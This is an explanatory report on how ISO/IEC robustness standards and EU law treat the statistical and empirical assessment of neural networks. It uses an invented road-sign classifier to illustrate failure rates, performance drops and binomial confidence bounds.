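# Statistical and Empirical Assessment of Neural Network Robustness in Standards

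## What is a statistical robustness assessment?

A statistical robustness assessment tests how well a neural network keeps working when conditions change. An assessor runs the network on many inputs, including some that are noisy, badly lit or otherwise altered, counts the wrong outputs, and compares the result with a threshold chosen beforehand. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) cover such tests in their 24029 series. The first part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), or TR 24029-1, is an overview. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), covers only statistical methods and is still a draft.

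A neural network is a program built from many small computing elements joined by weighted links. Each element combines its inputs, applies a non-linear function and passes the result on. A classifier is a network that outputs a label from a fixed list, such as "stop" or "speed limit 50". A training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network correctly labels most of the images in a training set. Nobody writes down the rules for choosing a label, and the trained network is hard to check by reading it. According to ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, the usual ways of validating software do not apply directly to neural networks because the networks are hard to explain and their non-linearity sometimes makes them behave unexpectedly.

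Developers therefore test the trained network on a test set, a collection of images with known correct labels that were not used in training, and measure how often it labels them correctly. This share is a fair estimate of how the network will do on new images, provided they resemble the test set. Robustness concerns how the network does on inputs that may not resemble the test set.

### A road-sign classifier

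The rest of this report uses an example with invented figures, in which a classifier reads road signs from a camera on a car. The classifier's developers test it on 10,000 photographs taken by day, at dusk and at night.

| Conditions | Photographs | Wrong labels | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day | 6,000 | 30 | 0.5% |
| Dusk | 2,000 | 20 | 1.0% |
| Night | 2,000 | 50 | 2.5% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |

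The failure rate is the share of test cases on which the network does not behave as required. Here it is 1.0% overall, so the pass rate is 99.0%.

Both figures describe only these 10,000 photographs. If the developers collected another 10,000 in the same way, they might count 93 wrong labels, or 108. They want to know the true failure rate, which is the probability that the network fails on a case drawn from a stated distribution. Nobody can observe this rate directly, and a confidence bound is the usual way to express how far above the measured rate it could plausibly lie. The true failure rate also depends on the distribution. Three in five of the test photographs show daylight, so a van that delivers only at night meets a different mix of images. If the rates in the table held exactly, the network's true failure rate on that van would be 2.5%.

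The performance drop is the difference between a network's performance in normal conditions and in altered ones. The classifier gets 99.5% right by day and 97.5% right at night, so the drop from day to night is 2.0 percentage points. In the draft Part 3, ISO/IEC treat the drop and the failure rate as two separate ways to judge robustness, each with its own threshold. They can give different results because the drop measures only how much performance changes. Suppose a second classifier fails on 10.0% of signs by day and 10.5% at night. Its drop is only 0.5 percentage points, so by that measure it is the more robust of the two, although it misreads about four times as many signs at night.

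A perturbation is a change made to an input. Instead of taking photographs at night, the developers could use software to darken the 6,000 daytime images, add random noise to them, or blur them. For other kinds of data, ISO/IEC mention power-line noise in heart recordings, background noise in speech, and typing errors, which a tester can imitate by swapping neighbouring characters in a sentence.

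Perturbing an existing input lets the assessor test a network without knowing the correct label, by comparing the outputs before and after the change. If the network classifies an image of a stop sign as "stop" but a darkened version as "give way", it has failed. This tests what the draft calls stability, meaning that the output stays the same under specified perturbations. However, the test does not measure whether the output is correct, so a classifier that answers "stop" to every image would pass.

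### Robustness, and three ways to assess it

In TR 24029-1, ISO/IEC define robustness as the "ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance under ...". They add that the report mostly deals with changes in the input data, but that the definition also covers hardware failure. A later ISO/IEC quality model for AI systems uses "degree" instead of "ability". In *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) interpret this change as a sign that robustness should be measurable.

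Nobody can test a network under "any circumstances", so ISO/IEC ask for narrower goals. They give robustness to inputs unlike those in the training set as an example of a goal that is still too loose. The same network could meet that goal completely or not at all, depending on which inputs the tester picks. A usable goal for the road-sign classifier would be that its accuracy on a specified set of 2,000 night photographs lies within three percentage points of its accuracy on a specified set of 6,000 day photographs. This goal has the form that TR 24029-1 gives to every statistically assessed property, which is one or more thresholds on chosen metrics over particular test data.

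The report sorts the available methods into three families, and explains them by the questions an evaluator can answer with each.

| Family | Question about the system | Question when circumstances change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical | Does a measured property reach its target? | How much does the measured performance move? |
| Formal | Can one prove the property over the whole domain of use? | Do the new conditions still lie where the proof holds? |
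| Empirical | Is the behaviour satisfactory in the scenario tested? | Does the property still hold in other scenarios? |

For the road-sign classifier, a statistical method produces the table of failure rates above. A formal method might prove that brightening or darkening one particular photograph, up to some limit, never changes its label. An empirical method might be a field trial in which an engineer rides in the car and judges whether the system recognises signs early enough. According to ISO/IEC, each method gives only a partial indicator of robustness, and the assessment comes from combining these indicators.

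Statistical and empirical methods both rely on observation rather than proof, and a field trial also produces data that one can count and average. The ISO/IEC report separates the two by reproducibility. A statistical method produces a measure that anyone can obtain again from the same specified dataset. If two laboratories test the same network on the same 10,000 photographs, both should find the same 100 errors. An engineer's verdict on a field trial includes expert judgement, and another engineer might have judged differently. For that reason, ISO/IEC say it is usually necessary to use both kinds of method together.

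The line is less clear than this suggests, because expert opinion also enters a statistical assessment when someone chooses the photographs. Two laboratories given the same photographs can reproduce the count, but TR 24029-1 concedes that there is no general method for judging whether a dataset is relevant and that the decision often rests on human judgement.

Researchers outside standards work mostly use "empirical robustness" to mean how well a network withstood a particular set of attacks, rather than what has been proved about it. Such a result is reproducible if the attack's settings are recorded, so it would fit better among the statistical methods in the ISO/IEC scheme. Wang and colleagues instead divide the field into verification and testing, and place some statistical techniques under verification. Readers who use both the standards and the research literature therefore have to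 check what "empirical" means in each document.

### Random changes and chosen changes

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has made small, deliberate changes to so that the network gives a wrong output, whereas noise, blur and darkness occur by accident. For example, an attacker could take a clear daytime photograph of a stop sign that the road-sign classifier labels correctly, and make some pixels slightly lighter and others slightly darker, choosing each change for its effect on the network's output. The two photographs look identical to a person, but the classifier labels the altered one "speed limit 80".

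ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 classes errors of this kind as built-in malfunctions of deep networks that are not simple to fix, and notes that the known countermeasures work only to a certain degree. According to Wang and colleagues, a German specification distinguishes adversarial robustness, where an active opponent designs the input, from corruption robustness, where natural causes such as ageing hardware or a shift in the data degrade the input. The specification treats adversarial robustness as a security matter and corruption robustness as a safety matter.

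The distinction matters for statistics because the two call for different kinds of claim. Wang and colleagues illustrate what they call local robustness with an image that a network correctly labels as a car: the network is locally robust if it also gives the label "car" to every version of the image rotated by up to 5 degrees. In symbols, write F(x) for the label the network gives to an image x, and δ for the largest change allowed. Then the network is locally robust at x if

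F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ,

where ‖x − x′‖ measures how far the altered image x′ is from the original. This is a statement about the worst case, and a single exception makes it false. A random test estimates something else:

the probability that F(x′) ≠ F(x), when x′ is drawn at random from the allowed changes.

This second quantity, the violation probability, is an average over perturbations of one given input. It is the chance that a random perturbation makes the network break the property.

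Suppose the network mislabels the car only when the rotation is between 3.10 and 3.11 degrees. If angles are drawn uniformly between −5 and +5 degrees, the violation probability is 0.1% and the pass rate is 99.9%. An assessor who tests 500 random angles has about a 61% chance of missing the failure. The claim that every rotation within 5 degrees is safe is still false, and an attacker needs only one angle in that range to make the network fail. A high pass rate on random cases therefore does not rule out failures that a deliberate search can find, and an image can be changed in far more ways than a single angle can.

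The draft Part 3 classifies adversarial robustness as "in-domain" robustness, which concerns special conditions within the system's intended domain of use. An input can lie inside this domain even if it would almost never appear in a random sample from it. The altered stop sign, for example, is still a daytime photograph of a stop sign, which is the kind of input the classifier is meant for.

### How binding the documents are

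The three parts of the 24029 series do not have the same standing. TR 24029-1 is a technical report, and under the procedural rules of ISO/IEC (2026) a technical report is purely informative and may contain no requirements, recommendations or permissions. Developers therefore cannot claim conformance with TR 24029-1. Publishing a technical report requires only a simple majority of the participating national members that vote.

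A technical specification may contain requirements. ISO describes it as a document for work still under technical development, or for cases where a full standard cannot be agreed on immediately. ISO publishes it for use and feedback, and it may later become a standard. Approval requires a two-thirds majority. One example is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), known as TS 4213. The draft Part 3 refers assessors to it for the metrics of a classification task.

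Part 2 of the series, on formal methods, is a full International Standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). Part 3 is meant to become one but is still a draft. ISO/IEC's catalogue entry lists it as a Draft International Standard under development, with the vote closed, and the Serbian standards institute's entry for the ISO/IEC draft dates that stage to 28 April 2026. The text may still change before publication, and its cover carries a warning not to refer to it as an International Standard.

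In the ISO/IEC (2021) drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement, which must be met to claim conformance, and "should" marks a recommendation, which the drafters consider particularly suitable without ruling out alternatives. The draft Part 3 uses both. An assessor shall determine the threshold for a performance drop before the assessment begins. At the earliest stage of a project, the developers should work from the intended domain of use to the perturbations that can occur in it. Under a standard worded this way, a developer who identified the perturbations by another route could still claim conformance, unless they set the threshold after seeing the results.

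Even a "shall" binds only those who choose to follow the document, unless a law or a contract refers to it. Some of the draft's requirements are also less strict than "shall" suggests. The drafting rules allow only objectively verifiable requirements and forbid phrases such as "sufficiently strong". Yet the draft requires verification and validation to cover the domain of use "as much as possible", and two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether 2,000 night photographs meet that requirement.

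## What do the standards ask an assessor to do?

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 describes a single robustness assessment from start to finish. The draft Part 3 spreads the work over a system's life, from the first plans to retirement, and adds rules for deciding whether a network passes. Both documents leave assessors to choose almost all the numbers.

### Six steps in TR 24029-1

The workflow in the 2021 report has six steps, which the developers of the road-sign classifier could follow like this:

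1. State the robustness goals. The developers choose what to test and which metrics to use, for example that accuracy by night must lie within three percentage points of accuracy by day. Other stakeholders, such as the car maker, may have to approve these criteria.
2. Plan the tests. The developers write a testing protocol that records the reasons for the tests, their design, the proposed analysis and the way the team will keep records. For its contents, ISO/IEC point to the definition of a clinical investigation plan, the document that governs a trial of a medical device. The developers also decide which unusual cases to include, such as signs half covered by snow.
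3. Conduct the tests on real roads, in a simulator, or both.
4. Analyse the outcome with the metrics from step 1. Here the drop from day to night is 2.0 percentage points.
5. Interpret the results. If 35 of the 50 night-time errors involve wet signs, reflections may be a bigger problem than darkness.
6. Decide whether the network meets the goal. A drop of 2.0 points is less than three, so on the measured figures it does.

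If the network misses the goal, the developers work out why and return to an earlier step, where they may add goals, change the metrics or plan new tests. This makes sense when the first test was badly designed. However, it also lets a developer who dislikes a result try again until they get a better one, and the workflow doesn't limit the number of rounds. Suppose a network is not good enough but has a 10% chance of passing any one round by luck. If each round uses new photographs, it has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five rounds.

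### Four choices in a statistical assessment

For statistical methods, ISO/IEC list four criteria, each of which requires the assessor to choose something.

The first is the testing data, which should span the distribution and the input conditions that matter for the application. The data can come from real measurements or simulation. ISO/IEC suggest using noisy data that the developers did not allow for in training, data from a similar application, or data from a different but equivalent source. They warn that the result can vary with the dataset.

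The assessor also chooses which configuration of the model to test. Developers often train a network with precise numbers and then round its weights so that it can run on a small chip in the car. Rounding can change the label the network gives a photograph when the top two labels had almost equal scores, so test results for the original network may not hold for the rounded one.

The assessor then chooses a metric. ISO/IEC note that some metrics are irrelevant or misleading for a given task. For example, if 2% of the signs in a test set are stop signs, a classifier that misses every stop sign but gets every other sign right has an accuracy of 98%.

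The last choice is how to decide whether the model is robust enough for the goal. ISO/IEC call for "an appropriate statistical test" to do this. For the road-sign classifier, such a test would calculate the probability of measuring a drop of 2.0 points if the true drop were three points or more. The developers would accept the network only if that probability were small. ISO/IEC do not name a test or say how small the probability should be. Their clause on statistical methods concentrates on the first three steps of the workflow, and the decision comes in the sixth.

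ISO/IEC consider it unlikely that test inputs vary enough to guarantee a system's performance. In Part 2, they add that statistics can demonstrate robustness, but proving it requires some form of formal analysis.

### Duties over a system's life

In the draft Part 3, ISO/IEC divide the life of an AI system into seven stages and add a clause for networks that keep learning after release. Throughout, the organisation must identify, document and evaluate the risks to robustness. The table lists the main duties at each stage and separates the requirements ("shall") from the recommendations ("should").

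| Stage | Required | Recommended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inception | Document the robustness objectives and metrics; set thresholds and justify them | Describe the type, variability and intensity of the expected perturbations |
| Design and development | Describe the data; set any missing threshold, and new ones for newly found risks | |
| Verification and validation | Test each part of the domain against its threshold; test perturbations separately where possible, and in meaningful combinations | Keep the test data independent in meaning from the training data |
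| Deployment | Take account of changed arithmetic and reordered calculations, where they apply | Check statistically that new hardware or software has not broken a threshold |
| Operation and monitoring | Regularly collect representative data and test again with the same thresholds | |
| Continuous validation | If the network keeps learning, test it on both the new and the previous data distribution and keep the results | |
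| Re-evaluation | Repeat the earlier assessments; document how the network and its domain have changed | Use several datasets that represent the domain as it is now |
| Retirement | | Make a final assessment, to help the designers of the replacement |

Some of these duties give developers a lot of discretion. They may wait until design and development to set a threshold, which they must then do in light of a baseline performance evaluation. They could measure a failure rate of 2.5% at night, then set the threshold at 3%, and still have set it before the formal assessment. They would have to justify the choice in writing, though.

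Which combinations must be tested depends heavily on how "meaningful" is interpreted. Five perturbations, such as darkness, rain, blur, glare and dirt on the lens, give 10 pairs and 26 combinations of two or more. Dirt and glare on a wet night is a realistic combination, but the developers decide whether to test it.

The monitoring duty requires more than a single test before release. On the night-delivery van, for example, regular samples should reveal the higher failure rate. The organisation decides how often to check, based on its risk assessment. ISO/IEC say only that high-risk applications need more frequent checks.

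### Inside and outside the intended domain

Before testing, the organisation must document the intended domain of use and state whether it is assessing in-domain or out-of-distribution robustness. It must also specify how the system should respond to perturbations, if the chosen method requires it.

ISO/IEC illustrate in-domain robustness with a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany. Background voices, a poor microphone and rare English loanwords are unusual but still belong to its domain. Out-of-distribution robustness concerns inputs or conditions that typically occur outside the domain, such as a speaker of Austrian German. Testing the recogniser on Austrian speakers shows users what to expect, but does not mean that its makers designed it for such speakers.

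A change in proportions also counts as out-of-distribution. If the intended domain has equal numbers of male and female speakers, the recogniser's overall performance can differ in a setting with 80% men and 20% women, even though that setting contains no new kinds of speaker.

The draft is slightly inconsistent here, because its clause titled "In-domain robustness assessment" also defines distribution-shift robustness, which covers data distributed differently from the training data. Two assessors could therefore file the van's results under different headings. This matters because the organisation has to document which kind of robustness it is assessing, and ISO/IEC recommend different methods for each.

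### Four kinds of expected behaviour

"Maintaining performance" can mean several things, so the draft contains four properties that an organisation can use to specify what it expects.

A network is stable if its output stays the same when its input changes. To test this, ISO/IEC suggest adding increasingly strong random noise to the input, or rotating or reflecting an image, and checking whether the output changes. Assessors need to choose these changes carefully for road signs, because the mirror image of "turn left" is "turn right".

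Sensitivity allows the output to change within limits. The developers might require that light fog never lowers the classifier's confidence in "stop" by more than ten percentage points. ISO/IEC give the example of a program that judges whether a text is positive or negative. Adding a positive phrase to the end of the text should raise the program's confidence that the text is positive, or at least lower it by no more than a set amount.

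Relevance concerns which parts of an input influenced the output, and whether a person finds that influence acceptable. For example, an analyst might discover that the classifier recognises a stop sign partly by its pole. ISO/IEC caution that each analysis holds for only one input, and that generalising from a few inputs amplifies the interpreters' bias.

Reachability applies to an agent that uses a network to control itself, where each output affects the next input. If the classifier sets the car's speed, a wrong label changes where the car takes its next photograph. The assessor tests whole sequences and checks whether any leads to a predefined set of states, such as driving at 80 km/h through a school zone. The test may miss some dangerous sequences, and ISO/IEC admit the probability of this is difficult to assess. They recommend statistical methods for this purpose only when the output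 space has few enough dimensions.

### Five routes to a decision

The draft describes five ways to turn test results into a judgement. Three give a pass or a fail, and the other two only compare networks.

| Route | What the assessor measures | Decision rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance drop | The difference in performance between expected and unexpected conditions | Robust if the measured drop is below a threshold set beforehand |
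| Targeted test | The share of test cases that fail under a known perturbation | Robust if the measured failure rate is below a threshold set beforehand |
| Separability metrics | An estimated lower bound on the smallest perturbation that changes the output | No pass mark; compare networks |
| Statistical reliability engineering | The violation probability | Robust if the violation probability is below a critical probability set beforehand |
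| Curvature analysis | How strongly the surface formed by the network's outputs curves | No pass mark; compare networks |

ISO/IEC recommend the performance drop especially for out-of-distribution robustness. Measuring the drop requires labelled data, because the assessor must count the correct answers in each condition. The two datasets can differ in size and source. The 6,000 day photographs and 2,000 night photographs in the road-sign example would be suitable if the day photographs represent the intended domain and light is the main difference between the sets. If the developers took the night photographs in another country, with different signs, the drop would reflect both the change in light and the change in signs.

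A targeted test suits perturbations that the developers understand well enough to model. It often uses pairs of inputs that differ only in the property under test, such as the same photograph with and without artificial fog. The assessor can then see which individual outputs changed, while two separate sets of inputs would show only the overall change in errors, so new errors on some inputs could cancel out improvements on others.

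Statistical reliability engineering uses methods from the study of rare failures in machines. A simulation searches the possible changes to an input and estimates how often the network breaks the property. In the draft, ISO/IEC contrast this with the targeted test, in which the assessor knows the perturbation in advance. ISO/IEC state that the statistical methods are not sound, meaning they can indicate that a property holds when it does not. They can still find counterexamples.

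Separability and curvature are indirect measures of robustness. They are based on the idea that a network is harder to disturb when its categories lie far apart or its outputs form a simple, nearly flat surface. ISO and IEC recommend against using either measure as an absolute assessment of robustness.

ISO/IEC cover adversarial attacks in a short clause titled "Measuring adversarial robustness", not as a separate route. They tell the assessor to fix the largest allowed change to an input and measure how often the network mislabels inputs changed within that limit. They name methods for creating the changes, such as the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which uses the network's weights to work out which way to change each pixel. The clause has no decision rule, but ISO/IEC also list adversarial testing as an example of the performance-drop route, so an assessor could apply that route's threshold.

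### A measured rate instead of a statistical test

The 2021 report, TR 24029-1, calls for using a statistical test to reach the decision. Under the draft's rule for targeted tests, by contrast, the system "shall be considered robust" if the measured failure rate is lower than the threshold. The rule for performance drops has the same form.

With few test cases, the measured failure rate can be far from the true one. If the threshold is 1% and the assessor tests only ten photographs, a classifier that misreads 5% of signs will pass about 60% of the time, with a measured rate of zero.

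The draft specifies neither a sample size nor a confidence level. Its closest guidance on sample size is a recommendation to use "a sufficient number of sequences" when testing reachability. Confidence intervals appear once, in an example about bootstrap resampling, where the developers draw new training sets at random from the original one and retrain the network on each. These intervals describe how much performance depends on the training data, so an assessor cannot use them to determine whether ten photographs, or 2,000, are enough to judge the finished network.

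The rule for statistical reliability engineering looks stricter because it refers to the violation probability itself rather than a measured share of failures. But the assessor has to estimate that probability, and the draft sets no limit on the estimate's error. One method it cites treats the question as a statistical hypothesis test, but ISO/IEC present this as an example.

Other requirements partly make up for this. The data must represent the domain, and the organisation must document and justify the design of its datasets. A dataset of ten photographs would be hard to justify. The organisation must also base its threshold on existing knowledge and good practice, so it could choose a lower threshold to allow for chance. A note in the draft refers readers to the ISO/IEC 5259 series and ISO/IEC 8183, whose titles concern data quality and the data life cycle, for detailed guidance on statistical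 assessment.

TR 24029-1 has the stricter wording, but it is not binding. If ISO/IEC publish the draft unchanged, a developer could claim conformance by comparing a raw percentage with a threshold, and an assessor who wanted a confidence bound would need a contract, a law or another standard that requires one.

### Where the documents stand

ISO/IEC published TR 24029-1 in March 2021. CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, adopted it without changes on 20 December 2023 as *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023). Like the original, the adopted version is only a technical report.

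The draft Part 3 has not moved on since the April vote, and ISO's catalogue lists neither a final draft nor a published edition.

Its companion on metrics is also changing. The current specification, ISO/IEC TS 4213, covers only classification. ISO/IEC plan to replace it with a full International Standard, DIS 4213, which also covers regression (predicting a number), clustering (grouping similar items) and recommendation. The Serbian standards institute lists the draft as registered on 29 May 2026, and it is now in the enquiry phase, when national members comment and vote. In the draft Part 3, ISO/IEC already tell assessors to take metrics for all four tasks from TS 4213, although the 2022 edition has them only for classification. An assessor of a network that predicts distances instead of labels will therefore need the replacement.

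### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2024, could make some of this voluntary work a legal matter. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk AI systems must design them to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life cycle, and must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate". Its second paragraph, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

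The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers amended the Act that July. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Lawmakers gave the late arrival of standards as one reason for the delay.

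Article 15 would not apply directly to the road-sign classifier even then. Motor vehicles are among the Annex I products to which only a few articles of the Act apply. The Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes the rules for these products' sectors. A face-recognition system that identifies people in a crowd would have to meet Article 15 itself.

The law presumes that a system meets the corresponding requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, describes the delays in producing these standards. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first one appeared in October 2026 and covers quality management. Neither TR 24029-1 nor the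 draft Part 3 is a harmonised standard, so following them does not give a provider this presumption.

The European standard on robustness is at an early stage. CEN and CENELEC first planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). The comment period on the Serbian version, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), closed on 6 January 2026. Robustness now has a separate part, prEN 18229-5. The German standards institute's project page, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives 4 August 2026 as the project's start date, about 16 months before providers will first need the standard.

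A separate CEN/CENELEC draft on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, *prEN 18282*, covers attacks, including adversarial examples and attempts to tamper with training data. CEN submitted it to enquiry on 7 May 2026, so it is further along than the robustness standard. The draft follows the Act in placing adversarial examples under cybersecurity, whereas ISO/IEC count resistance to them as a form of in-domain robustness. A provider could therefore need the results of one set of attacks for both a robustness report under the ISO/IEC draft and a cybersecurity file under European law.

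Until the European standards are ready, providers can use interim guidance, such as the robustness guide from Spain's AI regulator. A national guide can help them prepare tests and documents, but it does not carry the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

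## What does a pass rate say about the true failure rate?

The draft Part 3 lets an assessor compare the measured failure rate directly with the threshold, so a network can pass by luck. A confidence bound shows how large the effect of luck could be, provided the tests meet a few conditions.

### The binomial model

Suppose an assessor runs n tests on a network with true failure rate p. If each test is a separate draw from the same distribution, the number of failures X has a binomial distribution:

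P(X = k) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n tests fail. For a classifier with a true failure rate of 1%, 10,000 tests give 100 failures on average, and about 95% of such test sets give between 80 and 120.

The draws have to be independent. Ten photographs of the same sign, taken seconds apart, often all pass or all fail, so they carry less information than photographs of ten different signs.

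The network also has to stay fixed. If the developers repair a fault halfway through the tests, the earlier results describe a network that no longer exists. Some rules in ISO/IEC TS 4213 help with this. The identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023), forbids changes to the test environment during an assessment and any overlap between the test data and the training data. It also forbids developers from using the test set to tune their training settings. Tuning on the test set would produce a network that suits those particular photographs, and its measured failure rate would be too low.

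Finally, a pass rate depends on judging correctly whether each test passed. If 0.3% of the labels in the test set are wrong, a perfect classifier will appear to fail 0.3% of the time. Missed failures are more dangerous, because they make the failure rate look lower than it is. Checking software that misses one failure in five hides a fifth of the true failure rate. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from government bodies of nine countries and the European Union in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends checking automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample.

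An assessor should also be clear about which failure rate they want. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a technical report in February 2026, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. If the road-sign classifier always gives the same answer to the same photograph, its failure rate on the 10,000 test photographs is exactly 1.0% and needs no interval. But the car maker cares about signs the car has not yet encountered, for which 1.0% is only an estimate.

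### When every test passes

Suppose the classifier passes all n tests. A network with true failure rate p does this with probability (1 − p)^n. The assessor can rule out, at the 95% level, any rate that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest rate left over is the upper confidence bound, which solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. With no failures in 10,000 tests, the bound is 0.030%, or about one failure in 3,300 cases. With no failures in ten tests, the bound is 26%.

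The 95% means that if many assessors each ran their own tests and calculated a bound this way, at least 95% of them would get a bound above the true rate. The 95% figure is not the probability that this network's rate is below 0.030%. That probability would also depend on what the assessor believed before testing.

An assessor needs about 3.0 million tests with no failures to show in this way that a failure rate is below one in a million. If one test fails, the assessor needs about 4.7 million. A computer can classify that many images in a few days, but collecting millions of independent, correctly labelled photographs is much harder.

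### Four intervals for the same data

When some tests fail, there are several ways to calculate an interval. The table applies four of them to 10,000 tests.

| Method | No failures: one-sided 95% upper bound | 50 failures: two-sided 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal approximation | 0% | 0.36% to 0.64% |
| Wilson | 0.027% | 0.38% to 0.66% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.030% | 0.37% to 0.66% |
| Hoeffding | 1.22% | 0% to 1.86% |

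The normal approximation gives an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured failure rate p̂, where the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). It works well for 50 failures but is unreliable when failures are rare. With no failures, the standard error and the upper bound are both zero, as if the test had proved that the network never fails. With one failure in 200, the interval runs from −0.5% to 1.5%, although a failure rate cannot be negative. An author checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) warns against symmetric error bars that produce negative error rates.

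Wilson's method avoids this by using the standard error that each candidate rate p would produce. It keeps every p for which p̂ lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. The method is still approximate and can be slightly too optimistic. If the true rate were 0.028%, all 10,000 tests would pass 6% of the time, and Wilson's bound of 0.027% would then be too low.

The Clopper–Pearson method uses the binomial distribution directly. Its one-sided upper bound is the failure rate at which the probability of k or fewer failures is exactly 5%. For k = 0, this is the calculation in the previous section. The bound is valid for any sample size but is often a little higher than necessary.

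Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of p̂ + √(ln(20)/(2n)). It is valid but very loose here, because it assumes only that each result lies between 0 and 1. It allows for results as variable as coin tosses, but the results of a network that rarely fails hardly vary. The margin added to p̂ also shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so an assessor would need about 1.5 trillion tests with no failures to get the bound below one in a million. Hoeffding's inequality is more useful for fractional scores, such as the share of pixels that a network labels correctly in each image, because those do not follow a binomial distribution.

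*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper on small test sets, recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals over those based on the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation. A Bayesian interval combines the data with a prior belief about the rate. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, the upper bound for no failures in 10,000 is again 0.030%. For a pass-or-fail safety decision, Clopper–Pearson has the advantage that its error rate never exceeds the stated 5% as long as the binomial model holds.

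### Accepting a network that should fail

Suppose the threshold is 1% and the assessor runs 200 tests. Under the draft's rule, the network passes with zero or one failure. If its true failure rate is 2%, the probability of this is

0.98^200 + 200 × 0.02 × 0.98^199 ≈ 9%.

A network with a true failure rate of 1.5% has a 20% probability of passing. The assessor can instead require the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate to be below 1%. No network can then pass with 200 tests, because even zero failures give a bound of 1.5%. At least 299 tests are needed, and a network tested 299 times must have no failures. With 2,000 tests, the assessor can allow up to 12 failures.

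| True failure rate | Passes draft's rule, 200 tests | Passes bound rule, 299 tests | Passes bound rule, 2,000 tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 98% | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 22% | 79% |
| 1.0% | 40% | 5% | 4% |
| 1.5% | 20% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 2.0% | 9% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

With 299 tests, the bound rule protects users well but is hard on developers, because 78% of the time it would reject a network that fails half as often as the threshold allows. Running more tests fixes this and also makes the draft's rule better at rejecting networks whose failure rates are far above the threshold. However, under the draft's rule, a network whose true failure rate is exactly 1% would still pass nearly half the time, however many tests the assessor runs.

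With a threshold of 3%, the road-sign classifier passes if the rule uses the measured failure rate but fails if it uses the one-sided upper bound. The classifier got 50 of 2,000 night photographs wrong, so its measured rate is 2.5% and the upper bound is 3.15%. If the measured rate stayed at 2.5%, the developers would need more than 3,000 night photographs to bring the bound below 3%.

An assessor can plan the number of tests in advance. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, give the approximation

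N ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² · V / (θ₁ − θ₀)²,

where θ₀ is the threshold, θ₁ is the performance the developers expect and V is the variance of a single result. For a 5% risk of accepting a network at the threshold, z₁ is 1.645. For a 90% chance of accepting one that performs as expected, z₂ is 1.282. In their simulations, the formula worked well for a score with a threshold of 0.8: the sample size for a 90% chance of passing gave 90.3%. It is less reliable for rare failures. For a threshold of 1% and an expected rate of 0.5%, it gives about 1,700 tests, yet the table shows that even 2,000 tests give only a 79% chance of passing. For low failure rates, assessors should calculate the probabilities directly from the binomial distribution.

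### Many tests on the same photograph

Robustness tests often reuse inputs. An assessor might take 1,000 photographs and apply 50 amounts of fog, noise and darkness to each, which gives 50,000 results. These results are not independent, because if the sign in a photograph is dirty or half hidden, the classifier may fail on most of the 50 versions of that photograph.

Let m be the number of versions of each photograph and ρ the correlation between the results for two versions of the same photograph. Adding up the variances and correlations shows that the variance of the average is larger than for independent results by a factor called the design effect:

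1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With m = 50 and ρ = 0.3, this is 15.7. The 50,000 results are therefore equivalent to 50,000/15.7, or about 3,200, independent ones, and the standard error is about four times what a calculation assuming independence would give. Adding more versions of each photograph would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent results would never exceed 1,000/0.3, or about 3,300, however many versions were added. If the assessor used 2,000 photographs with 25 versions each, the 50,000 results would be equivalent to about 6,100 independent ones.

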